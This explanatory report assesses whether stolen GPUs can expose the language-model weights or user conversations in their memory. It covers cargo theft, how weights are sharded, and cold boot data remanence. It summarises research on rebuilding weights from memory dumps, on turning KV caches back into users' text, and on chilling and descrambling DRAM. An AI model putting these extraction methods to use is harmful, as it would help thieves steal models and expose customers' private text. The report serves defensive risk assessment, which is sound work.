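# Can a stolen GPU expose the model weights it was processing?

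## Where model weights sit in an accelerator, and how accelerators get stolen

A large language model's weights are the very long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has all of them and knows the model's architecture can run the model without the developer's permission. For the model to answer at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the memory of an accelerator, which is a processor built for AI arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), with its own memory. Accelerators are compact, expensive and scarce, so thieves steal them. A theft deprives the owner of the hardware and may also expose whatever was in its memory.

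Whether a stolen GPU takes any model weights with it depends on where the weights were when the power went off and on the type of theft. Most GPU thefts that make the news involve hardware that had not yet run anyone's model.

### From the drive to the chip

Weights start out as files on solid-state drives, either inside the server or elsewhere on the network. These drives use flash memory, in which each cell traps electrons behind a layer of insulation. The electrons stay trapped for years without power, so a thief can read a drive a month after unplugging it, unless the owner encrypted it.

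When an operator starts the model, a program on the server's main processor (the CPU) reads those files into host memory, the machine's ordinary working memory. Host memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Because the capacitors leak, a refresh circuit reads and rewrites every row of cells, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Without power, the refreshing stops and the contents fade quickly, but not instantly.

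The weights travel from host memory to the accelerator over the PCIe link, the standard connection between a motherboard and its plug-in devices. The link stores nothing beyond small buffers, though a device attached to it could record unencrypted traffic. Loading a model only copies the weights, and operating systems commonly keep a file's contents in spare host memory in case a program reads them again. A second copy of the model can therefore remain there long after loading has finished.

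The accelerator's own memory is on the far side of the link. In datacenter accelerators this is usually HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of DRAM inside the same package as the processor. Workstation cards and some server cards use GDDR, graphics DRAM in separate chips soldered around the processor. The difference matters to anyone trying to get at the chips, but both types lose their contents unless they are constantly refreshed.

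Weights finally reach the processor itself, whose caches and registers use SRAM. An SRAM cell stores a bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors, and keeps it without refreshing for as long as the power is on. The cells take up a lot of room, so a chip has little SRAM. Nvidia's H100, a datacenter accelerator from 2022, came with 80 GB of HBM but only 50 MB of level-two cache. A large model cannot fit on the chip, so the processor streams weights in from HBM for each step of text it generates, overwriting each batch with the next.

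Accelerators also have a small amount of flash memory for firmware. It keeps its contents indefinitely without power, but it holds startup code and settings, not the model. So every part of an ordinary accelerator that normally holds weights needs power to keep them.

Newer machines separate host and accelerator memory less sharply. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA joins CPU and GPU by a faster connection called NVLink-C2C and lets software treat their memories as one pool. Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM, and each CPU has up to 1.5 TB of low-power DRAM. An operator can store data in either, so a defender who considers only the HBM may miss data in the DRAM.

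The pool also holds activations, the temporary numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next as it processes an input. The software soon reuses their space, except for some that it keeps in the KV cache. This cache stores the "keys" and "values" that the model uses to refer back to earlier text, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. Unlike weights, which are the same for every user, a KV cache belongs to particular conversations, and somebody who recovered one might learn what customers had written. That would be a privacy breach, possibly a bad one, but nobody could run the model from the cache.

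### What a thief has to disconnect

The easiest accelerator to steal is a PCIe card, a board that plugs into a slot on the motherboard. With the server off and the lid open, a thief unplugs the card's power cable, undoes the screw at the bracket and releases the latch on the slot. Some paired cards also share a bridge connector along the top edge. Removing the card takes minutes with a screwdriver, and it fits in a backpack.

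Large AI servers more often use modules, with eight on a shared baseboard. A module has no power cable because power and data both run through connectors on its underside. To remove one, a thief has to shut down the server, slide it or its GPU drawer out of the rack, take off a heavy heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, undo the mounting screws and lift the module straight up. The module is then useful only to someone with a matching baseboard. Taking the whole server may be more worthwhile, but it is harder to do unnoticed. Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX H100, for example, weighs about 130 kg.

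In a 72-GPU rack, a thief would naturally take a whole tray. A Vera Rubin tray holds four GPUs on two "superchips", boards that combine a CPU with GPUs. The tray is fully liquid-cooled and plugs into a spine of NVLink connectors, through which the rack's GPUs exchange data. To remove it, the thief has to pull the network cables and then disconnect the tray from the spine, the coolant lines and the rack's shared power supply. The tray is hard to run outside such a rack, but it includes the CPUs and their memory, so the thief also gets the host memory, which is left behind when only a GPU card is stolen.

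All of these removals cut the power, and none of the three forms has a battery to keep its DRAM refreshed afterward.

### Theft in transit, theft from a site, and tampering

Thieves steal new accelerators from trucks and warehouses between the factory and the data center, before anyone has loaded a customer's model onto them. The loss is financial and can be very large.

A card stolen from an office workstation or a server stolen from a machine room may have been running a model minutes earlier, so it matters how quickly the memory fades. The thief needs access to the room, and is therefore more likely to be an employee, a contractor or a burglar than a hijacker.

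An attacker can also tamper with a machine by attaching a device to it while it stays in place and keeps running. This is the worst of the three cases for the weights, because the memory is powered and full, and data keeps moving through it. Tampering belongs under theft because it can happen before one. For example, a server that is stolen on Friday may have had a device on its memory bus since Monday.

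Published reporting is lopsided. It has a great deal to say about trucks.

### The cargo thefts of 2026

The broadest figures come from CargoNet, a theft database owned by the insurance-data firm Verisk. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) lists 677 incidents in the United States and Canada between April and June, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier, while estimated losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), reported thefts fell 25 percent over the first nine months of the year and the average value of the stolen goods rose 72 percent. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at nearly $725 million.

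These totals cover all cargo, including seafood and copper. For AI hardware alone, the usual source is Overhaul, a company that sells supply-chain security. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Overhaul has tracked more than $150 million in AI cargo losses since it began counting. *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses*, in the trade magazine Land Line, gives the same sum as the loss for this year alone, but it also confuses Overhaul with CargoNet, so Rogelberg's version is probably right. Land Line also quotes Overhaul as finding that single losses now regularly exceed $30 million and that such thefts happen weekly. That is hard to believe, because weekly losses of $30 million would total $390 million over thirteen weeks, more than Verisk's estimate for stolen cargo of every kind in the second quarter.

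The evidence for individual cases is somewhat firmer. *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026) covers a disappearance from Oakland. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* relays an NBC News investigation that counted over $100 million in stolen computing and related gear since June, and IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* adds some destinations. An earlier article, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026), describes goods that sheriff's investigators recovered in Illinois.

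| Date (2026) | Place or route | Reported value | Goods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month not given | Reno, Nevada | $38 million | Data center equipment | Tom's Hardware |
| June | Mojave Desert area, bound for Fayetteville, Georgia | $13 million | Server equipment | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
| June | California, bound for Texas | $10 million | Server rack components | Tom's Hardware, IBTimes UK |
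| June | Jacksonville, Florida; recovered near Chicago | About $1 million | Data center power equipment | Rogelberg, IBTimes UK |
| 29 August | Oakland, bound for Fort Worth, Texas | $11.4 million | Six pallets of Nvidia hardware | Brink |

Only the Oakland report names Nvidia hardware, and the police have not confirmed the value or the exact goods. A truck with a food company's logo picked up the goods as scheduled, drove south, stopping several times for hours, and disappeared in San Bernardino County. The victim went to the police on 13 September, and as of early November no one had been arrested. Tom's Hardware points out that the NBC investigation does not mention GPUs, though servers on their way to AI data centers may well contain them.

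Thieves mostly use fraud. They break into the email or freight-exchange accounts of brokers and carriers, read the shipping schedules, and then collect the load under someone else's identity. Force is less common, but in the $13 million and $10 million thefts a car hit the escort vehicle and the truck drove on. In the $10 million theft, the tracking app also apparently received false coordinates. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation, describes two escorted trucks lost in much the same way. These may be the same two thefts, so adding them to the total would risk counting them twice. Investigators suspect that the truck drivers were involved.

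### Why these thefts say little about weights

An operator copies model weights onto an accelerator only after it has been manufactured, tested, built into a server, delivered and installed. Factory tests need only test programs, not a customer's model. Land Line quotes Overhaul's report as saying of AI racks that "all of it moves on ordinary roads before it is installed". Accelerators stolen before installation have normally never held a customer's weights, so there are none to recover from their memory.

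Some accelerators in transit are used, because operators send faulty cards back for repair, move servers between sites and sell old ones. They travel on the same roads as new stock, in similar boxes. A police report may not distinguish used hardware from new, but the owner's records should.

Resale value explains the thefts without assuming that the thieves want model weights. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs roughly $550,000 in the United States and sells for more than $1.1 million in China, where American export controls restrict supply. Berkeley professor Olaf Groth gives nearly the same prices for a "chip" in ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026), but they fit a whole server much better. The stolen hardware sells at a premium, whereas most stolen goods sell at a steep discount, and Tom's Hardware reports that the thieves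 have overseas buyers ready before the theft. IBTimes UK notes that it is not publicly known where any particular shipment ended up.

The other stolen goods fit the same explanation. The gangs also take copper wire, fiber-optic cable, routers and Bitcoin mining machines, none of which would interest someone looking for a language model. In September thieves in Fremont, California, stole two trailers, apparently because one had Nvidia branding, and abandoned them after finding 40,000 pounds of sand inside.

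Theft for resale is not always harmless, though. Tom's Hardware reports that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 accelerator have tripled in price on the Chinese black market, so used equipment is now also worth stealing for resale. A thief who takes an A100 server from a working machine room may not care about the model it was running until it was unplugged, but the next owner might.

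## How much of a model one accelerator holds

A card stolen from a running server may have held a whole model, an eighth of one, or little more than one percent. The share depends on the model's size and how the operator divided it among accelerators.

### The arithmetic

A model's size in memory is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits used for each, divided by eight:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

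Developers mostly train with 16 bits or more per parameter. Before serving a model, they often quantize it, which means rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. At 8 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 GB, so one 80 GB card can hold all the weights with 10 GB left for the KV cache. A thief would need to take only that card to have all the hardware the model was running on.

A one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes about 500 GB, more than any card described so far can hold. If the model is split evenly, each accelerator holds one part, called a shard, which is 62.5 GB with 8 accelerators and about 7 GB with 72.

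Models of this size are now common. Mistral released open weights for its 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model in October (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion (Business Standard, *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*). The leading American companies generally keep their parameter counts secret, so we use open-weight models, which anyone can download, as proxies.

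Real models are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The formula gives 1,400 GB for Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured its files at 1,561 GB. Models take more space because 4-bit formats also store a scale factor with each small group of weights, and developers keep the more sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model in which only the parts that hold 97 percent of the parameters get fewer bits. If those take 4 bits and the rest stay at 16, the remaining 3 percent fill about 11 percent of the space. For the same reason, going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the memory requirement in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) by less than half, from 646 GB to 370 GB.

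| Model | Total size | Accelerators | Each holds, if split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits | 70 GB | 1 | 70 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 | 62.5 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 72 | 6.9 GB |
| Kimi K3, as measured | 1,561 GB | 8 | 195 GB |
| Kimi K3, as measured | 1,561 GB | 16 | 98 GB |
| Kimi K3, as measured | 1,561 GB | 32 | 49 GB |

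The memory on each accelerator has grown along with the models. With 288 GB, one Rubin GPU could hold the whole K2-Horizon model at 4 bits. *Kimi K2.5*, a guide from the open-source project behind the vLLM serving software, describes running a model of about one trillion parameters on four accelerators. The four GPUs in a Vera Rubin tray have 1,152 GB in total. A thief who takes one tray from a rack could therefore have every shard of a trillion-parameter model, if the operator had placed them all on that tray.

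### What is in a shard

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer consists mainly of large matrices of weights. Operators have three common ways to divide the model among accelerators.

Tensor parallelism gives every accelerator a slice of every matrix. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide for Kimi K2 Thinking on TensorRT LLM* describes splitting a trillion-parameter model across eight accelerators this way. Each accelerator multiplies its slice by part of the input, and they then combine their results. If a matrix is split by columns, for example, the layer needs the sum W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈, and a thief with one accelerator can compute only one of the eight terms. The output is therefore wrong from the first layer on, and the slice can't generate a coherent sentence by itself. The slice does reveal the number of layers, the approximate dimensions of the matrices and the number format.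 Someone could also compare it with public models to find out whether the developer had started from one of them.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), a post about the SGLang serving software, describes splitting Kimi K3's 93 layers into eight groups of about 12 to process prompts. These are the most usable shards, because complete layers compute exactly what they computed in the full model. But a middle group needs the output of the layers before it, and only the layers after it can use its own output. A well-funded thief might train replacements for the missing layers. It is unclear how much that would save over training a model from scratch, but with one group out of eight it is probably not much.

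Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which now include most of the largest models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each accelerator holds some of the experts whole. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 of them per token. If 16 accelerators share the experts equally, each holds 56 per layer. A stolen card would then have, on average, one of the 16 experts a token needs in each layer, if the router used all experts equally.

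The rest of the layer may be complete, though. LMSYS puts Kimi K3's attention weights, which relate each token to the text before it, at about 72 GB. One common arrangement copies all of them to every card, so a thief with one card would have the attention weights of every layer and a sixteenth of the experts. The model still wouldn't run properly, because the missing experts hold most of its parameters.

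Operators also mix these methods. Hyperstack runs Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 cards by splitting the attention matrices 32 ways and giving each card 28 whole experts per layer. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 128 H200 cards. A defender who knows only the model and the number of cards can estimate how many gigabytes of weights a stolen card held, but needs the configuration to know which weights they were.

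The shards of a divided model work as the full model only as a complete set. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3 barely fits in one eight-GPU B300 server, so a thief who took that server would have every shard.

### Many copies of the same shard

A busy service runs several replicas, each a complete copy of the model on its own group of accelerators. Lambda, another cloud company, uses 16 GPUs for one replica of Kimi K3. Some operators keep separate replicas for processing prompts and for generating answers. LMSYS tested a setup in which one group of eight GPUs processed prompts and fed four groups of eight that generated answers, which put five copies of the weights on 40 GPUs.

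Two cards from different replicas of a model may hold the same shard, so stealing the second gives a thief no new weights. If the model were split eight ways and the thief took cards at random from a large fleet, collecting all eight shards would take about 22 cards on average, or 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8). With the model split 72 ways, it would take about 350.

On the other hand, a thief who is missing one shard can look for it in many places, and the weights stay the same until the developer updates the model. The defender therefore has to consider earlier losses too. Seven cards that disappeared one at a time from three sites could together contain most of a model if they held different shards of the same version.

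### Cards used for training

Training takes far more memory per parameter than serving. For every weight, the software also stores a gradient, which it uses to adjust the weight, and optimizer state, usually running averages of past gradients. With the widely used Adam optimizer and a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, the total is usually 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. Not counting activations, a 70-billion-parameter model then needs 1,120 GB, which would fill fourteen 80 GB cards.

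A card stolen from a training cluster has usually held a smaller part of the model than one used for serving. The weights may also be unfinished, although near the end of a training run they can be almost as good as the released ones.

Reinforcement learning combines serving and training, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from their scores. LMSYS ran both for Kimi K3 on the same 64 GPUs, using LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices. The serving software peaked at about 225 GiB per GPU, and the trainer needed about 155 GiB at the start. Each GPU had only 277 GiB, so the two ran alternately. The base model's 4-bit weights stayed in GPU memory during both phases.

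### From raw memory to a working model

Even if a thief obtained a copy of a card's memory with no bit errors, it would be billions of unlabeled numbers in a row. To use them, the thief would have to work out where each tensor (an array of weights) begins and ends, what shape it has and where it belongs in the model.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem for small models, to help forensic investigators. Its example is a self-driving car that keeps learning after it is sold and then misreads a traffic sign. The manufacturer's original copy no longer matches the model in the car, so an investigator needs the one in memory. The paper's tool takes images of host and GPU memory. It finds the running Python program in host memory, follows its data structures to a description of the model's layers, and uses the addresses recorded there to locate the weights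 on the GPU. It then loads the weights into an empty model with the same structure.

The researchers tested the tool on five kinds of model in three versions each of two software frameworks. It recovered all 30 models completely, taking between 74 seconds and nearly six hours, and each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. The largest had 94.6 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model. Size may not be the main obstacle, since recovery time depended more on the framework than on the number of parameters.

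Needing the host memory is a bigger problem for a thief. Oygenblik and colleagues found only plain buffers of numbers on the GPU, and considered it impossible to tell where tensors started and ended without the data structures in host memory. A thief who took only a PCIe card would not have that memory, and if the thief took a whole server or tray, the contents of host memory would have to survive along with those of the GPU.

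Jain, Go and Mahajan, however, argue in *CloakLM* (June 2026) that today's serving software lays out weights so regularly that the missing description hardly matters. The software reserves large continuous regions of memory and fills them in the order in which it loads the layers. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 91 percent of the address ranges they examined corresponded to continuous stretches of physical memory.

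To test the argument, the researchers copied the memory of a running GPU, grouped neighboring pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) into segments, and reordered the segments until the assembled model gave a known correct answer. This worked for up to 11 GB of weights, equivalent to 16 Llama layers, and took about eight hours. They didn't use a map from host memory, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture and had at least one input with its correct output.

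This is good evidence that a small model's weights aren't safe just because its description is lost. It is weaker evidence about a shard of a large model, because the search ended when the model gave the right answer, and a thief with only one of eight shards can't run the model to check. The architecture of a proprietary model may also be secret, though a thief who works for the operator might know it.

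### Shuffling the weights

CloakLM is a defense of about 300 lines of code that loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages around the GPU's physical memory. The GPU's address tables still direct the serving software to the right data, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic to hinder anyone recording traffic on the link or copying memory through it.

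Scattering reduced the continuous share from 91 to 2.4 percent for Llama 3.1, and from 96 to 1.6 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same method then could not reconstruct even 64 MB of weights within eight hours, because the 32 pages they fill can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

Jain and colleagues tested models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on one or two GPUs and measured no slowdown in ordinary operation. One shuffle took between 1.6 and 3 seconds. Repeating it every 1,500 steps left performance stable, but shuffling more often slowed the service. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

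Their stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". They accept that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover data at some level, and they exclude attackers who can read the mapping between addresses and physical pages. Both limits matter in a theft because the thief has physical control and may also have the mapping. GPU drivers commonly keep the address tables in the GPU's own memory, so a complete copy of that memory might include the tables needed to undo the shuffle.

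The 64 MB result also shows only that one brute-force search failed. A cleverer attacker might sort pages by their statistical patterns or, if the model is a modified version of a public one, match them against the public weights. CloakLM adds little overhead and makes a partial copy harder to use, but an operator assessing a loss shouldn't count it as encryption.

### Reading customers' conversations

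A card that holds only a fraction of the weights may hold a much larger share of the users' text. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers keep a conventional KV cache, which takes about 27 KB per token. Tensor parallelism cannot split this cache, so each of the eight cards has a full copy. In LMSYS's test, each card had room for 1.5 million tokens, or about 40 GB. One stolen card would have held an eighth of the weights and the conventional cache for perhaps a million words of conversation. Some of those conversations could already have ended, because serving software keeps old entries in case a user continues.

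*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cache, though not readable itself, can be turned back into text. The researchers used 1,000 real chatbot conversations and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their most successful method guesses the next token, runs the model on the guess and compares the result with the stolen cache. If the two match closely, it accepts the token and moves on to the next. With a calibrated matching threshold, the method recovered nearly all of the text from a single layer's cache.

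*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) explains why guessing can work. It proves that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, so the activations identify the prompt. The paper's algorithm recovered every 20-token prompt in a test on the small model GPT-2. The proof doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers and could in principle make two prompts produce identical activations. Longer texts are also at risk. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites the recovery of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3, with a token-matching score of about 87 out of 100.

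All of these methods need the model's weights. Luo and colleagues failed when they used LLaMA-7B's weights on a cache from LLaMA-2-7B. A public base model's weights worked partly on a cache from a modified version of that model. Word-for-word overlap, where 1 is a perfect copy, was 0.87 with the first layer's cache but only 0.12 with a middle layer's.

So a stolen card tends not to expose both secret weights and readable conversations. If it was running an open-weight model, the thief can download the already public weights and use them to try to read the conversations in the cache. If it held one shard of a secret model, the thief has some of the valuable weights but usually lacks those needed to decode the cache.

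The first card in a pipeline may be an exception. It normally holds the table that turns tokens into numbers, the first layers, and the cache those layers produced. The guessing method requires roughly these things, so a thief with that card might be able to read what customers had typed, but couldn't run the model from it.

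## How long memory keeps its contents after power is cut

At room temperature, ordinary DRAM usually loses its contents within seconds of a power cut, though a few modules take minutes. Very cold memory can hold its contents for an hour or more. This effect is called data remanence, and reading the memory before the data fades is called a cold boot attack. A thief normally needs much longer to remove an accelerator than its memory takes to lose its data.

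### Why the bits fade

Some DRAM cells leak their charge much faster than others. The standard refresh interval of 64 milliseconds is set for the leakiest cells in a warm machine, and nearly all the others can hold their data much longer. *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) describes tests of DDR3 modules, the usual main memory of computers in the early 2010s, at refresh intervals of up to two seconds. Every module kept its data for at least 256 milliseconds. Even at the longer intervals, only tens of cells out of billions failed at temperatures below 20 °C. These modules still had power. Cutting it changes the voltages around each cell, so an unplugged module may lose its data sooner than one that is powered but not refreshed.

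Heat speeds up the leakage. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) reports that in 368 low-power DRAM chips, a rise of 10 °C multiplied the number of cells failing within a given interval by about ten. A modest drop in each cell's retention time, well short of tenfold, can cause that increase, because few cells fail at such short intervals to begin with. A common rule of thumb is that retention time halves with every 10 °C rise, and memory standards halve the refresh interval, to 32 milliseconds, above 85 °C.

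A cell that has lost its charge reads as 0 if one side of its capacitor is permanently connected to ground, and as 1 if that side is connected to the supply voltage. The connection depends on the cell's position in the chip. This resting value is called the cell's ground state, even when it is 1. In random data, half the cells already hold their ground state and still read correctly after the memory has faded completely, so an error rate of 50 percent means that none of the data is left.

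Cells decay in a regular pattern, which makes errors in a recovered copy easier to repair. A cell that still reads as the opposite of its resting value has almost certainly kept its original bit, so only the other cells are in doubt.

### The original cold boot experiments

In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007, with SDRAM, DDR or DDR2 memory. They filled part of the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, cut the power for a set time, and counted the wrong bits after restoring it. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the fastest machine lost everything in about 2.5 seconds. The slower ones took minutes. A 1999 desktop had 41 percent of its bits wrong after one minute, and a 2003 laptop had 42 percent wrong after six.

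The loss followed the same curve in every machine, starting slowly, speeding up, then leveling off near the end. Individual cells failed in nearly the same order each time. The researchers pointed out that an attacker could therefore repeat the conditions of the theft on the same chips, measure when each cell fails, and use those measurements to correct the stolen copy. About 0.05 percent of cells typically decayed to the opposite of the value expected from their neighbors.

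Memory keeps its contents much longer when it is cold. Halderman and colleagues sprayed the modules of four machines until they reached about −50 °C, and after a minute without power at least 99.9 percent of the bits were still correct. One module spent an hour in liquid nitrogen outside the computer and came back with 0.17 percent of its bits wrong. An experiment in 1978 had already kept data in DRAM for a week in liquid nitrogen. Their new contribution was an attack that used the surviving data to recover disk encryption keys and defeat several widely used products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault.

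They also noticed that newer memory tended to lose its contents faster, which they attributed to its denser cells. But they doubted the trend would continue indefinitely, because manufacturers want long retention times to reduce the power used for refreshing.

### DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5

In *On the Practicability of Cold Boot Attacks*, Gruhn and Muller (2013) could not reproduce the attack on DDR3 memory, and the copies they obtained looked random. *Lest we forget* (Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling, 2016) explains that the data had not necessarily faded, because Intel's memory controllers had begun to scramble it.

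A scrambler flips each data bit it writes wherever a pseudorandom stream of bits has a 1, and reading the data through the same scrambler flips the bits back. Scramblers were originally meant to prevent the current spikes and interference caused by long runs of identical bits. But the stream depends on a number chosen at power-up, so a module moved to another computer normally produces unreadable data. Bauer and colleagues descrambled such data with at most 128 bytes of known content, because the stream repeated so often.

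Scrambling makes stolen memory harder to interpret, but it is not encryption. Intel improved the scrambler for DDR4, increasing the number of 64-byte patterns per memory channel from 16 to 4,096, but Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues also defeated this version in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017). Memory contains many blocks of zeros, and scrambling a zero block writes the pattern itself into memory. The researchers used a mathematical relationship to identify these blocks, collected all the patterns from less than 16 MB of memory, and recovered the key to an encrypted disk.

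They also tested five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules, which lost a large part of their data within three seconds at normal temperatures. At −25 °C the modules kept 90 to 99 percent of their data during a five-second move to another machine. In *Cold Boot Attacken auf DDR2 und DDR3*, Lindenlauf (2015) found that individual modules vary widely even within one generation. After ten seconds without power at about −30 °C, the best of eleven DDR2 modules had three wrong bits in ten million, and the worst had more than one in ten.

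The most recent figures come from two studies by the firmware company 3mdeb. *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024) compares a DDR5 laptop module, which lost everything in under a second, with a 4 GB DDR4 desktop module, which took about two minutes. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) extends the tests to twelve modules at 18 to 19 °C. Most had nothing useful left after about three seconds. The 4 GB module was again the only one to last more than a few seconds, and an 8 GB module from the same product family lost almost everything immediately.

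| Memory | Tested by | Temperature | Time without power | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDRAM, 1999 desktop | Halderman and colleagues | Operating | 60 s | 41% |
| The same | Halderman and colleagues | −50 °C | 300 s | 0.0001% |
| DDR2, 2006 laptop | Halderman and colleagues | Operating | 40 s | 50% |
| The same | Halderman and colleagues | −50 °C | 80 s | 0.18% |
| DDR3, 3 modules | Lindenlauf | −35 to −30 °C | 10 s | 0.0007–0.07% |
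| DDR3 and DDR4, 7 modules | Yitbarek and colleagues | −25 °C | About 5 s | 1–10% |
| DDR4, slowest module | 3mdeb | 19–20 °C | 10 s | 6% |
| The same | 3mdeb | 19–20 °C | 60 s | 46% |
| DDR4, 4 GB laptop module | 3mdeb | 19 °C | 1 s | 34% |
| DDR5, 8 GB laptop module | 3mdeb | 18 °C | 1 s | 50% |

3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) finds no practical difference between DDR4 and DDR5, or between shutting a computer down properly and cutting its power. It recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving a computer unattended.

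That is sensible advice, but the measurements behind it are rough. 3mdeb ran each series only once. One desktop took about five seconds to light its power LED after the power came back, so some "immediate" restarts may have left the memory unrefreshed for several seconds. Scrambling may also explain why all three modules in the DDR5 desktop showed 50 percent errors however quickly the power returned. A scrambler that had chosen a new stream would produce that error rate even if the data were perfectly preserved. 3mdeb describes turning off Intel's memory encryption on that machine, but doesn't mention turning off the scrambler. The other three machines each had at least one module that kept some data, so their results don't have this problem.

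### What this implies for HBM and GDDR

A limited literature search found no measurement of how long HBM or GDDR keeps data after a power cut, so any estimate must be inferred from measurements of other types of DRAM.

Both kinds of memory use the same leaky capacitors. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that HBM2, an older generation of HBM, draws about as much current for refreshing as ordinary DRAM. This current mostly reflects the number of cells in the chip, so it is weak evidence of how long they hold their charge. *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023) cites a study that used retention errors to estimate the temperature of HBM2. That method could work only if the number of errors depends on temperature in HBM2 too. The best guess is therefore that HBM keeps its contents for a few seconds at room temperature,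 though some stacks may last for minutes.

HBM that has just been running a model could easily be at 80 °C, because it sits beside a processor that draws hundreds of watts, under the same heat sink or cold plate. By the rule of thumb, memory at 80 °C loses its contents 64 times as fast as at 20 °C. A retention time of three seconds at 20 °C would shrink to about 0.05 seconds, and two minutes to about two seconds. The real times would be somewhat longer because the chips start cooling as soon as the power goes off.

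The memory loses power when the server shuts down, before a thief starts removing the hardware. Removing a PCIe card takes minutes, and accelerator modules and trays take longer. In 3mdeb's tests, all at room temperature, even the memory module that kept data longest had nothing left after two minutes. An accelerator unplugged and carried away without special preparation therefore almost certainly has no readable weights in its DRAM.

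Special preparation would mean cooling the memory before cutting the power. The researchers could do this because computer memory modules are exposed and can be sprayed while the machine runs. HBM is inside the processor's package, under the cooling hardware, and an accelerator running a model would overheat if that hardware were removed. An attacker could also leave the accelerator in place and restart the machine, which shortens the interruption to seconds, but would then have to get around any memory clearing the hardware does at startup.

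Host memory is a better target for someone stealing a whole server. It usually runs cooler than HBM, often comes on removable modules like those in the experiments, and may contain a second copy of the weights. The thief would still need to chill it before cutting the power.

### How bit errors damage weights

Suppose someone reads the memory in time, but a fraction *p* of the bits are wrong. If the errors are random, a weight of *b* bits is intact with probability (1 − *p*)^*b*.

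| Bits wrong | 16-bit weights intact | 8-bit weights intact | 4-bit weights intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| 10% | 19% | 43% | 66% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because some chips and regions lose data sooner than others. At the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more weights intact and damages the rest more heavily.

The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent sets the power of two, and the mantissa supplies the finer digits. In a weight of 0.02, which is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by 0.6 percent, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to roughly 7 × 10³⁶.

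A single weight that large outweighs everything else in the layer's sums and makes the model's output nonsense. A 70-billion-parameter model with 0.1 percent of its bits wrong would have about 70 million such weights, so the copy could be useless as it stands even with 98 percent of its weights intact.

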